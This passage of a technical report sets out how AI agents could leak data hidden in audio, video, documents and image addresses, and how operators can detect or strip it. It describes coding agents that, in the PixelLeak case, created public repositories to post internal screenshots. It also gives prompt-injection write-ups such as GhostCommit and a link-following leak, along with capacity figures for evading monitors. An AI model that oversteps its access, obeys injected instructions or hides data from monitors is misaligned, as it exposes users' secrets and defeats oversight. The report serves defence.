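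Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, including re-recording through a loudspeaker and voice conversion, and none survived all of them. *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* (2026) reports erasing the data hidden by WavMark and two other systems while keeping sound quality high, although watermarks embedded in a codec's representation resisted removal. These results are encouraging for an operator who wants to remove hidden data, but a sender who knows which processing the operator uses can choose a watermark that survives it.

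#### Detecting a watermark in sound

Operators can also run published watermark detectors on outgoing audio. Detecting a mark is easier than reading its message. After EnCodec compression at 6 kilobits a second, Brulec and colleagues' detector still found DeltaMark in 92.5% of marked clips, though the receiver recovered the full message from only 37%. The detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean clips in that test, but 15.1% after the researchers added white noise.

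Such a detector looks only for the watermark it was built to find. The probes in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* identified with 84% accuracy which of ten schemes had marked a recording, but they work on pairs of recordings, and a monitor usually has only the version the agent sends. Some speech services also watermark their output for legitimate reasons, so finding a watermark does not prove a leak.

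### Speech that a model generates

Many speech generators work like language models. They produce a series of tokens, which are short codes for sound, and choose each one at random from the likely candidates. A sender who controls those choices can encode data in them, as with image generators.

*MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) sorts an audio generator's tokens into 20 groups, placing tokens that compression tends to confuse in the same group. The payload and a secret key determine which group the generator favours at each step. The receiver turns the sound back into tokens and recovers the payload from their groups. Much of the signal survives compression because a token that changes usually stays in its group.

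*MARC* spreads 12 bits over 384 tokens, or 32 tokens per bit. On unmodified audio, the receiver read an average of 97.3% of the bits correctly across speech, dialogue and music. This figure is probably too high for a leak, because the receiver in these tests used the expected payload to line up the recording. Someone receiving stolen data would not know the payload in advance.

A sender could also accept less redundancy. A free choice among 20 groups carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so 384 tokens could carry up to 1,660 bits. To reach that limit, the generator would have to assign every group equal probability at every step, and the receiver would have to read every token correctly. A practical rate for this method would be well below the limit.

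*EchoMark* (2025) hides 12 bits in the simulated echo that makes speech seem to come from a particular room. Message accuracy stayed above 98% even with heavy background noise, but fell to 54% when the researchers reduced the recording to 8,000 samples a second, the rate of a traditional telephone call.

An agent that writes and performs its own speech can also hide data in the wording, pauses and pitch. At 150 words a minute, 30 minutes of speech a day contains 4,500 words. If one word in ten has an equally good synonym, word choice would carry 450 bits. If each of 300 sentences can end with either of two pitches and either of two pause lengths, delivery would carry another 600 bits. The total would be 1,050 bits a day, or four keys.

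Metere tested hiding data in wording, using text rather than speech. The encoders chose between synonyms, contracted and full forms, and active and passive sentences. Without a defence, the receiver recovered essentially all the data. Wording survives any compression that leaves speech intelligible. It also survives transcription, which would remove data hidden in pauses or pitch.

### Video

A video file contains a sequence of frames, usually a soundtrack, and the results of many choices that the compression software made. Take one minute of video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second. One hidden bit for each colour value would give:

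1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 1,800 frames = 11.2 billion bits, or 1.4 GB

That would be enough for 140 customer tables, but almost nobody sends uncompressed video. At a streaming rate of 5 million bits a second, the entire file is only 37.5 MB, and the payload cannot exceed the size of the file. A more realistic estimate adds up what each part might carry:

- **Frames.** Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and video compression stores much of their content only once. If a sender put one message of Chunky Seal's size, 1,024 bits, into each second of video, and it survived video compression, a minute would carry 61,440 bits.
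- **Soundtrack.** At DeltaMark's rate of 16 bits every three seconds, a minute of sound would carry 320 bits.
- **Compression choices.** H.265, a widely used video standard, divides each frame into squares of up to 64 by 64 pixels and splits them further where the picture is detailed. Different splits can look almost the same, so the choice of split can carry data. A frame of this size has about 510 large squares. One bit for every ten squares, in one frame out of eleven, would give about 8,400 bits a minute.

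The total is about 70,000 bits a minute, or almost three pages of text. If a video platform compresses the file again, it splits the squares afresh and destroys the data stored in the original splits.

#### Detecting hidden data in H.265 video

*A H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Algorithm Based on CU Block Structure Gradients* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for data hidden in these splits. It examines the boundaries between blocks and how the compressor predicted each block's content from its neighbours, because changing a split often changes the best prediction method too.

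They tested it against four hiding methods, at two resolutions and three compression strengths. The payloads were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 "bits per cover", where a cover must mean a small unit of the video rather than the whole file. When the training and test videos came from the same conditions, accuracy ranged from 76.67% to 100%, with the lowest figure for the smallest payload in lower-resolution, lightly compressed video. Three earlier detectors, which look for changes in other parts of the compressed data, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

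These accuracies may be somewhat inflated. The 807 test clips came from only 36 source videos, and Zhang and colleagues divided the clips at random, so the detector probably trained on some of the same scenes it was tested on.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for cover-source mismatch, the loss of accuracy when a detector meets material made differently from its training data. They trained detectors on 1,080-line video with data hidden by two of the methods, then tested them on 480-line video that used the other two. Two competing neural networks became less reliable, especially with small payloads, while Zhang and colleagues' own detector held up better. Both sets of video came from the same collection of standard test sequences, mostly camera footage with some animation. An agent's screen recordings and generated clips could differ from the training videos much more than the test videos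 did.

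## Finding and removing hidden data in documents and other files

Document formats such as PDF, Word and Excel have parts that viewing software never displays. A sender can hide data in those parts without changing the visible page, so the main limit on capacity is file size. In a picture or recording, by contrast, the payload has to share space with something that a person sees or hears.

*Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains how a PDF can contain data that a viewer doesn't display. The file's body consists of objects, such as pieces of text, images and fonts. A table gives the position of each object, and a trailer gives the position of the table. The viewer uses the table to find objects, so it generally doesn't display an object that the table omits. The format also sets few limits on what can lie between objects. Editing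 software may add its changes to the end of the file and leave the old version in place, where a reader won't see it.

Newer Office formats are built differently but have the same weakness. A Word or Excel file is a ZIP archive of text files written in XML, a structured language, as Lagadec explains in *OpenDocument and Open XML security (OpenOffice.org and MS Office 2007)*. The archive can also hold macros (small programs), scripts and embedded objects.

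### Where to look

The NSA lists eleven kinds of hidden data in PDFs and has also published inspection guides for other formats, including Office files, web pages, WAV audio and PNG images. The table combines the PDF list with hiding places in other files.

| Hiding place | What it can hold | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, title, software and free-text fields, for the whole file or for one picture in it | Replace with fixed values |
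| Comments and revisions | Review notes, tracked changes, deleted text, old versions of a page | Keep only the final text |
| Hidden sheets, layers and text | Spreadsheet tabs, drawing layers, white text on a white page, text behind a picture | Keep only what a reader sees |
| Embedded objects | Attached files, scripts, sound, video, fonts | Remove, or inspect each as a separate file |
| Search index | Words from earlier versions of the document | Remove |
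| Unused space | Data between objects, or objects missing from the file's table | Write a new file |
| After the end of the file | Anything | Write a new file |
| Archives | Files inside files, archive comments, password-protected contents | Unpack every level and reject what won't open |
| A second format | A complete file of another type | Write a new file |
| Order of records or fields | A message in the sequence itself | Sort into a fixed order |

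Most of these places can hold as much data as the file size allows, but the capacity of ordering is limited by the number of items. A list of *n* different items has *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so choosing one freely can encode log₂(*n*!) bits. The order of 58 table rows is enough for a 256-bit key. Objects in most PDFs can also appear in any order, and a file with 1,000 objects could carry about 8,500 bits this way. Fifty such files a day would carry 426,000 bits, or almost 18 pages of text, without making the files any larger.

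### What 50 documents a day could carry

Suppose the example deployment's documents are ten-page reports with one chart each. The text is about 10 KB after compression, the chart 60 KB and the embedded fonts perhaps 100 KB, so a normal report is about 170 KB. If the operator's only control is a cap of 10 MB per file, each report has room for another 9.8 MB of hidden data. Fifty reports a day could carry 491 MB, or 49 of the 10 MB customer tables. A terabyte of model weights would take about five and a half years to send this way, compared with 35 years through the deployment's images at one bit per colour value.

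A report that used all of this space would be nearly 60 times its normal size. Spreading one customer table over the day's 50 reports would add 200 KB to each, more than doubling its size. An operator who compares each file's size with its visible content should notice either increase.

A size check misses more hidden data when normal reports vary more in size. If the standard deviation is 30 KB and the operator flags any report more than three standard deviations above the average, the limit is 260 KB, and a sender could still hide about 90 KB in an average report. If sizes follow a bell curve, about one clean report in 740 would trigger an alarm, or one every 15 days.

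The operator can also check the average size of the day's 50 reports, which varies much less than the size of a single report. Its standard deviation is 30/√50, or 4.2 KB, so a limit three standard deviations above normal leaves room for only 12.7 KB of hidden data per report. This check would cause a false alarm about once in two years.

| Control | Hidden data per report | Hidden data per day | What could leave in a day |
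|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB cap | 9.8 MB | 491 MB | 49 customer tables |
| 1 MB cap | 830 KB | 41.5 MB | 4 customer tables |
| Flag any report above 260 KB | 90 KB | 4.5 MB | Almost half a customer table |
| Flag a day's average above 182.7 KB | 12.7 KB | 636 KB | 212 pages of text |

Operators can make a more precise comparison by rebuilding each report from its visible content. If a 370 KB report shrinks to 170 KB, then 200 KB of the original had no visible purpose. This excess is a warning sign, but it can have innocent causes, such as inefficient compression, unused fonts or a high-resolution photograph displayed at a small size. A normal size doesn't show that a file is clean either, because a payload can replace an innocent part, such as a font, and leave the size unchanged.

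### Why deleting metadata is not enough

Hidden data in documents has caused embarrassment for decades. In 2003, the British government published a Word file about Iraq's security services, and its revision log revealed who had worked on it. In 2005, readers recovered classified passages from a US military report by copying the blacked-out text and pasting it elsewhere. In *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021) recount both cases and examine whether security agencies now remove such data from their files.

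They downloaded 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries and sorted them by how thoroughly somebody had cleaned them:

- 41% had complete metadata
- 35% had some metadata fields missing
- 16% had no visible metadata but still leaked information
- 8% had no leak that the researchers could find

Adhatarao and Lauradoux counted the last two groups, 24% of the files, as sanitised, but about two-thirds of those still leaked information. The NSA did no better than most. Of the 82 files from its website, 13 had no visible metadata, and none reached the top level of sanitisation.

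Exiftool, a popular program for editing metadata, removes the reference to a PDF's metadata but leaves the metadata itself in the file. Adhatarao and Lauradoux found 1,237 files that agencies had cleaned with exiftool, and recovered the metadata from all of them with a simple text search. Another 4,959 files had been produced without metadata, but some of their other objects revealed which software the author had used.

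This study measured accidental leaks, which are easier to find than deliberate ones because the researchers knew what author names, folder paths and software versions look like. An encrypted payload looks like random data, so a file in the study's cleanest group could still contain one.

The presence of metadata is also a poor warning sign because nearly every document has some. Adhatarao and Lauradoux collected more than 500,000 scientific papers and found only one sanitised paper. An operator who investigated every document with hidden data would investigate almost all of them, so it makes more sense to remove the data from every file.

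### Rebuilding the file

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) replaces a file with a new one that contains only approved content. For outgoing documents, the process could work as follows:

1. Software running in isolation identifies the format from the file's contents, not its name, and reads the whole file. It rejects encrypted files, damaged files and formats that the operator hasn't approved.
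2. The software extracts only the elements on a permitted list, such as headings, paragraphs, tables and pictures. It drops everything else, including elements that it doesn't recognise.
3. It removes each attached file or sends it back to the first step. Pictures go to a separate process that re-encodes them.
4. It writes a new file, in a simpler format where possible, with fixed metadata, standard fonts and objects in a fixed order.
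5. A different program checks that the new file contains only permitted elements, that its text matches the visible text of the original, and that its size is in proportion to its content. Any file that fails goes into quarantine.

This process copies only what is on a permitted list, whereas ordinary cleaning deletes what is on a list and so misses any hiding place that its designers didn't think of. The first step is isolated because a malicious file can attack the software that reads it.

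A simpler output format makes the final check much easier. The PDF specification that NSA cites is 1,310 pages long, and viewers try to repair files that break its rules, so it's hard to be sure that a PDF contains nothing extra. A plain text table has only characters, separators and line breaks, which a short program can check. The operator can also turn each page into an image, which removes the document's internal structure. But text in a colour very close to the background could survive as faint differences between pixels, and readers could no longer search or copy the document's text.

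Saving a Word document as a PDF does not by itself remove all sensitive metadata, according to an NSA warning quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Text behind a picture in Word also remains accessible in the PDF (NSA, 2008). Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that converting a PDF to PostScript, an older page format, and back removed a lot of hidden information, but they had difficulty determining exactly what remained.

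NSA's 2008 procedure for PDFs comes closer to a full rebuild:

1. Clean the source document before converting it.
2. Update Adobe Acrobat, turn off scripts and restrict outside content.
3. Check that the file will convert without errors.
4. Regenerate the PDF without attachments, comments, scripts or form fields, and reduce the resolution of its images.
5. Run a final search for hidden text and other leftovers.

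The software has changed since then, but the guide's account of what the procedure misses is still useful. The final search removes text that exactly matches the background colour and some text that nearly matches it. The procedure does not remove text whose colour is just outside the tool's tolerance, or pictures hidden behind other pictures. NSA wrote the procedure to prevent unintentional releases, and a sender who knows the tolerance could choose a colour outside it.

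Document Inspector, Microsoft's built-in tool for Office files, removes some hidden items but only warns the user about others, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Document Inspector Sniffs Out Hidden Data in Office Files*. When no person is watching, as with most agents, the system needs to block any file that triggers such a warning.

### Files valid in two formats

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats. The same file might open as a photograph in one program and as an archive of documents in another. A security filter that recognises only the photograph will apply only its checks for photographs.

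In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public reports of cyberattacks and found 15 attacks that used polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format, along with 30 sample files. Attackers mostly used them to get malicious code past security software, but polyglots can also hide data being exfiltrated. Koch and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security tools detected none of 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG image and a Java program.

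To test detectors, Koch and colleagues built polyglots that imitated the real attacks and ran five existing tools on them. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of polyglots a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best existing tool scored 93.32%, and PolyConv, a neural network they trained for the task, scored 99.20%.

These scores are hard to apply to an agent's outgoing files, because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. On that mix, a program that flagged every file would score 97.7%, higher than any of the existing tools. PolyConv's score is consistent with any false-positive rate from zero to about 34%. The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range, since PolyConv ranked polyglots above ordinary files almost perfectly (0.99998 out of 1 on a separate measure). But even a 1% rate would cause a false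 alarm about every two days in a deployment that sends 50 documents a day, so an operator should measure the rate on the agent's own files.

A bigger problem is that the data set contains no PDFs or Office documents. Koch and colleagues collected 13 file types, including images, archives, scripts and programs, and say they can't guarantee that their models will work on formats missing from the training data. PolyConv also has a maximum input size, so it could miss a second file hidden deep inside a very large one.

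An agent can leak data without a polyglot. It can add an encrypted payload that isn't a valid file of any type, so a polyglot detector has no second format to find. The receiver can then extract the payload with a custom program. Koch and colleagues excluded similar files from their survey because the hidden part didn't follow a published format.

Rebuilding a file removes this kind of payload as well as polyglots. Koch and colleagues wrote a tool called ImSan that opens an image and copies the picture into a new file without the metadata. They inspected the new files by hand and confirmed that ImSan had disarmed all 392 image polyglots in their test, so the true failure rate for similar files is probably below 0.8%. They didn't test commercial CDR products or polyglots based on other kinds of file.

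An exact copy of a picture preserves anything hidden in its pixels. In a 2021 attack that Koch and colleagues link to the North Korean group Lazarus, the attackers stored malicious code in the compressed image data of a PNG file. Converting the PNG to BMP, an uncompressed format, decompressed the code and made it usable.

### What official export rules require

Governments have long had to move files out of classified networks without leaking secrets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the term "cross domain" for transfers of data between systems with different levels of trust. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a vendor of these systems, restates older NCSC principles. They include converting complex data into simple types, verifying the result and treating embedded data the same way.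 Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) is based on the same reasoning.

NCSC replaced that guidance in 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new approach uses a series of functions that build confidence in data as it moves, and that NCSC is retiring its original patterns for importing and exporting data. *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that six new design principles replace the old ones for new systems and that NCSC has promised template designs. An operator whose supplier claims to follow NCSC's export pattern should ask which version the supplier means.

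Australia's rules put more weight on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires a trustworthy source, which can be a person or a service, to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. For manual exports, such as copying data to a USB drive, it also calls for checks of protective markings, such as "SECRET", and, if the data comes from a SECRET or TOP SECRET system, keyword searches of all text. GCSB, the New Zealand agency that sets similar rules, makes both checks mandatory before any export.

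These checks are good at catching a person who attaches the wrong document, but much weaker against an agent that hides data on purpose, because an encrypted payload contains no keywords or markings. According to the history of *ISM-0669*, one of Australia's controls, the March 2022 version required checks of data format, type and size for manual exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, but the December 2022 version lists only signatures and keywords. A company that borrows Australia's rules for its agents would do well to restore the format and size checks.

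It is also better for the software to rebuild the file before a reviewer signs it, because a reviewer who signs the agent's original file vouches for parts of it that no viewing program displays. After a rebuild, the reviewer sees and signs the version that will leave.

Commercial CDR products may also need stricter settings to remove hidden data from outgoing files. The consultancy Logiq lists CDR among the controls for importing files, where the main concern is harm to the receiving system. A tool designed to prevent that harm may leave comments and hidden sheets in place because they can't infect a computer, but in an outgoing file they can contain a customer table.

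### What rebuilding breaks

Cleaning a file affects its interactive features most. NSA's procedure removes scripts, attachments, embedded media and the ability to switch layers on and off, and turns form fields into plain text. It also removes the tags that help screen readers describe a page to blind users. NSA recommends generating new tags from the cleaned file, although these will probably work less well than the originals.

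Sanitizing a spreadsheet removes its macros and, under a strict list of permitted content, its formulas. The recipient still sees the right totals but can't change an assumption and recalculate them. Allowing formulas would make this possible but weaken security somewhat, because data can be hidden in a formula's text or in the choice between equivalent ways to write the same calculation. An operator could permit only a short list of approved formulas and generate them from a template.

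Rebuilding also invalidates digital signatures, which depend on the exact contents of the signed file. If the agent's documents need a signature, the operator has to add it after the rebuild. A contract that somebody else has already signed would lose its signature if rebuilt, so it needs a separate route, ideally one that compares the outgoing file with a trusted copy.

### What rebuilding leaves

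Even a perfect rebuild keeps what the document is supposed to contain, and a sender can hide data there too.

Spreadsheet cells can hide data in digits they don't display. Excel keeps up to 15 significant digits, but a cell may show only two decimal places. A cell that displays 1,234.56 has room for nine more digits, or about 30 bits. A workbook with 1,000 such cells could carry about 30,000 bits, and 50 such workbooks a day could carry 62 pages of text. Writing only the displayed digits to the new file removes this capacity.

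The last displayed digit is harder to protect. If nobody would notice it being off by one, each cell could still carry one bit, and the 50 workbooks could leak 195 keys a day. The operator can prevent this by comparing the figures with the database they came from, or by having trusted software insert them. Neither works for figures the agent estimates itself.

A document's wording can carry less hidden data. At one bit per ten words, the rate estimated earlier for speech, a ten-page report of about 5,000 words could carry 500 bits. Fifty such reports a day could carry 25,000 bits, enough for about one page of text or 97 keys. Converting the reports to plain text would not remove any of this hidden data.

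## Checking what current content filters inspect

Companies that deploy agents often already filter what the agents send. Moderation models grade text, pictures or sound for harmful content, such as violence. Guardrail services apply moderation and related checks to an AI application's inputs and outputs. Data loss prevention (DLP) software searches outgoing data for sensitive material, and some products can read the text in a picture. Secret scanners search source code for passwords and keys. All four look for predefined kinds of content, and a well-hidden payload has no recognisable content.

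### Moderation models and guardrail services

According to OpenAI's guide *Moderation*, the company's free moderation model accepts text and images (up to 20 MB per image) and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. Only six categories apply to images: one for sexual content, two for violence and three for self-harm. The other seven, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. An image sent without text always scores 0 on these seven because the model doesn't check for them.

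The guide doesn't mention hidden data. No category covers business secrets either, so a screenshot of a customer table would probably pass even though the data is plainly visible.

A model of this kind is also unlikely to detect a hidden payload by accident, because many image classifiers first shrink a picture to a fixed size. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 image to 256 by 256 makes each new colour value roughly the average of 16 old ones. Random data in the lowest-order bits typically shifts a colour value by 0.7 of a step, and averaging 16 values reduces the typical shift to about 0.18 of a step. Almost none of the payload remains in the copy the classifier processes, but the recipient still gets the full-sized original.

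Agents send files through tools, which complicates filtering. OpenAI's moderation covers the arguments of a tool call (the text the agent passes to the tool) when they appear in the conversation. If the agent attaches a chart by file name, that text contains the name but not the chart, so the operator would have to submit the chart separately. Moderation can also fail and return an error instead of scores, in which case a cautious system would hold the file until the check succeeds.

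Microsoft's Foundry guardrails grade text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four severity levels. Microsoft says the default settings in the classic version of Foundry also address copyrighted material and prompt injection. The prompt injection check could prevent a leak by blocking the instructions that cause it, but it would not stop a malicious add-on that hides data without instructing the model.

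Content filters cover audio less than images. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists both audio and video as unsupported. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that its filters don't apply to prompts and outputs processed by audio models such as Whisper, a speech-to-text system. An operator can transcribe the agent's speech and moderate the transcript, which would catch a password read aloud. But the transcript contains only the words, and the example deployment's 30 minutes of daily speech could carry 43 million bits in the sound itself.

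Tencent Cloud, a Chinese provider, offers moderation for audio recordings of up to three hours. Its specifications call for 128 to 256 kilobits a second, but uncompressed speech at 24,000 samples a second runs at 384 kilobits a second, so an operator might have to compress the speech before the check. The operator should then send the customer the compressed version, because the filter will not have checked the original file.

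The Azure image moderation service accepts images of up to 4 MB and 7,200 by 7,200 pixels, according to *Exercise*, a Microsoft training unit on image guardrails. An image with those maximum dimensions takes up 156 MB uncompressed, so many large images need heavy compression to meet the 4 MB limit.

The table compares these products with the two kinds of text-matching filter.

| Filter | Formats | What it looks for | Stated size limit | Hidden data among its targets? |
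|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | Text and images | 13 categories of harm, six of them in images | 20 MB per image | No |
| Microsoft Azure image moderation | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF, WebP; only the first frame of an animation | Harmful content | 4 MB; 50 × 50 to 7,200 × 7,200 pixels | No |
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Text and images | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm; by default also copyrighted material and prompt injection | Not stated | No |
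| Tencent Cloud moderation | Common image, video and audio formats | Not stated | Images 10 MB; video 5 GB and 100,000 frames; audio 600 MB and three hours | Not stated |
| DLP with text recognition | Documents, and images that contain readable text | Card numbers, keywords and other defined text | Varies by product | Only if the data is readable text |
| Secret scanners | Source code and other text | Passwords and keys in known formats | Varies by product | Only if the data matches a text pattern |

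The size limits determine which files a filter can open, but they do little to limit leakage. Three 4 MB images could hold the 10 MB customer table.

A product may do more than its supplier promises in the documentation. The supplier might check for hidden data without advertising it, since attackers read documentation too, or might add such checks later. But an operator can't rely on a check the supplier hasn't promised, and only a test can show whether one exists.

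### Reading the text in a picture

DLP products such as Microsoft Purview and Google's Sensitive Data Protection can use text recognition to convert letters and digits in an image to ordinary text, then search that text for patterns. This method suits a screenshot that displays a card number, but it can fail even in that case.

If text recognition reads 99% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it would read all 16 digits of a card number correctly 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). A rule that requires a valid checksum would miss most misread card numbers, because the last digit is chosen so that any single wrong digit makes the checksum invalid. A screenshot with ten card numbers would still almost certainly trigger an alarm. The software would read a 40-character key correctly only 67% of the time. A rule that compares the text with a list of the company's actual keys would miss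 any misread key, but one that searches for the key's usual opening characters would tolerate some errors in the rest.

Much sensitive material has no fixed pattern. A picture of an unreleased product may contain only ordinary menu labels, and a customer's name looks like any other name. General AI models may not reliably recognise such material from its context. For its *ScreenLeak* benchmark, screenpipe, a developer of screen-recording software, asked three models to summarise what was on a screen. Names leaked into 50% to 83% of the relevant summaries, and references to code repositories into 43% to 100%. Web addresses and most strings that looked like passwords did not leak. screenpipe attributes the difference to leading models having been trained to withhold text in familiar key formats.

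In a second test, screenpipe asked models to mark where personal data appeared in 221 synthetic screenshots of programs such as Slack and Outlook. A mark counted if its overlap with the correct box was at least 30% of the total area the two covered. Screenpipe reports that the models failed. The result matters most to an operator who wants to black out sensitive text automatically, which requires its exact position, and less to one deciding whether to block the whole picture. Screenpipe built the benchmark itself, and synthetic screenshots may be easier or harder than real ones.

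None of this helps against steganography. If a sender hides a card number in the least significant bits of a photograph's pixel values, the picture shows no digits for the software to read.

### How PixelLeak got past the scanners

Glow's investigation of leaked screenshots, published in September 2026, shows what can happen when nobody inspects the images an agent sends. The 13,000 or more screenshots came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a Fortune 500 travel company and a frontier AI laboratory, and were stored in more than 900 public code repositories.

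Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer's ordinary request that a coding agent change the look of some software and prove that the change worked. The reviewers needed before-and-after screenshots. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that GitHub's image upload for code reviews worked only in a web browser, while the agents worked from a text-only command line. Some agents therefore put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them.

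Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a private version of the game Minesweeper. The agent had to show reviewers the new header colour without adding extra files to the project. It worked out that images in the private repository would appear broken in the review because GitHub's image server fetches them without logging in, so it created a new public repository for two screenshots. The test shows how the leak happens under ordinary instructions, but not how often agents choose this solution.

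The workaround also spread. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, an open-source program that puts code-review screenshots online. At several large companies, the agent had found the program on its own. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Some showed features weeks or months from release.

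Glow warns that scanners "read text, not pixels", so they can't match a billing record in a screenshot. In 93% of cases, the images were also outside the GitHub organisation that the company's security team could see, in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent running on a developer's laptop posted images of a utility company's billing records to the developer's personal account. The security team didn't notice, and the images were still online when Glow contacted the company.

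Better text recognition inside the company's own repositories would therefore have missed most of these cases. A filter on the laptop or the company network, where the upload began, could have inspected the pictures before they left, but it might have caught the billing records and let the unreleased features through. Requiring approval before agents create public repositories would have been simpler and would have worked without inspecting any pictures. Glow also recommends searching the accounts of current and former employees, including files attached to software releases, which don't appear in a repository's ordinary file list.

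The figures come from a company that sells security software for AI on employees' computers, and they count only the images Glow found. They are still strong evidence of a gap in how images are inspected.

### GhostCommit

In GhostCommit, by contrast, the leak was deliberate. The ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City demonstrated the attack in July 2026. Its aim was to steal the contents of a project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. Antipov (2026), in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, a Russian-language report, describes two stages:

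1. The attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change includes a harmless-looking file of rules for AI agents, which refers to a picture. Instructions to the agent appear as text in the picture.
2. After the project accepts the change, a developer asks an agent for an unrelated piece of code. The agent reads the rules, opens the picture and follows the instructions. It copies the secrets into the new code as a list of numbers, which the attacker can read once the code is public.

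The agent takes its instructions from the picture and leaks the secrets in source code. In one test, it wrote the .env file as 311 whole numbers, one for each byte, and the researchers recovered an exact copy. That is 2,488 bits, or almost ten 256-bit keys. Anyone who opened the source file could see the numbers, but NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that secret scanners did not flag them because they don't convert such a list back into text before searching it.

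The researchers also tested two automatic code reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, and neither raised an alarm. CodeRabbit skips images by default. According to Antipov, there was still no warning when the text in the picture included the words "malicious prompt injection" and an open demand to read the .env file. A subtle attack might have fooled a reviewer that had read the picture, but any tool that read text this blatant and checked it for malicious instructions should have raised an alarm.

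People may not have checked what the filters missed. A study of 6,480 proposed changes in 300 active public projects found that 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a program.

Whether the secrets leaked depended more on the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) than on the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet copied the secrets when it ran inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but refused inside Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tried there. Operators therefore need to retest a model when they move it to a different harness.

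The researchers then built a reviewer that reads images. On 80 new proposals, it missed one attack, caught every attack that used a picture and raised no false alarm on 30 harmless changes. However, a tool with a false-positive rate of almost 10% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarm on only 30 harmless changes. If that rate applied to the example deployment's 200 images a day, it would produce about 20 false alarms daily. Even so, the test shows that a filter can catch readable instructions in pictures when it is built to inspect them.

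### Leaks through image addresses

The usual defence against leaks through image URLs is a list of permitted addresses, and several recent cases show how these lists can fail.

Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a 2025 case in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Its list of permitted image addresses still contained an expired domain. Researchers from Noma Security registered the domain and received customers' details in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

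In a case from January 2026, the e-mail program Superhuman permitted images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. Forms can save data sent in a web address, so an injected instruction could send the contents of private e-mails to an attacker's form through an image address. Superhuman has fixed this. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes another image-address leak in a coding agent. The agent's maker fixed it soon after a report in June 2025.

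A short web address can give access to a much larger file. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, the agent could e-mail its own user without approval, and images in those e-mails loaded from outside servers when the user opened them. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a password. An attacker could have the agent put such a link in an image address and then use the link to download the whole file. A 200-character link is only 1,600 bits, but the file behind it might be a 10 MB customer table. An estimate of a channel's capacity must therefore include the data that links and passwords sent through it can unlock.

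These leaks can also happen through ordinary links. In a case from July 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude's web-fetching tool so that Claude could not invent an address containing stolen text. But researcher Ayush Paul found that Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. He set up a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. The site received the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow links on fetched pages.

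Paul had published every address used in that attack, and none contained private data, so a filter that inspects each request separately would have no reason to block any of them. The information was in Claude's choice among 26 links, and each choice can carry up to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). The attack applied the principle of Simmons's two keys to a widely used AI product.

### Steganography in public cases

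None of these public cases shows a deployed agent leaking data through steganography. Paul's demonstration used a covert channel in the broad sense, but it didn't hide data in a picture, recording or file. The PixelLeak screenshots showed secrets openly, GhostCommit's secrets were numbers in source code, and the image-address leaks used web requests.

Public cases give only limited reassurance because they are skewed towards the leaks that are easiest to see. Glow could find the screenshots because they were public and readable. A picture with an encrypted payload would look like any other picture in the same repository, and its recipient would have no reason to report it.

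According to US prosecutors, Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric (GE), used steganography in 2018 to hide company files on turbine technology in a photograph of a sunset, then e-mailed the photograph to a personal account. GE was already monitoring Zheng's work computer, where it had earlier found encrypted files. A jury convicted Zheng in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

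A mail filter would have found very little evidence in the picture itself. GE got better evidence from the computer Zheng used to prepare it. Operators of AI agents can get similar evidence by logging the commands and code an agent runs. An agent asked for a sales report has no obvious reason to run code that rewrites a finished chart's pixels. But if a malicious add-on altered the chart inside its own program, the agent's log might show only an ordinary call to a charting tool.

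### Testing an operator's own filters

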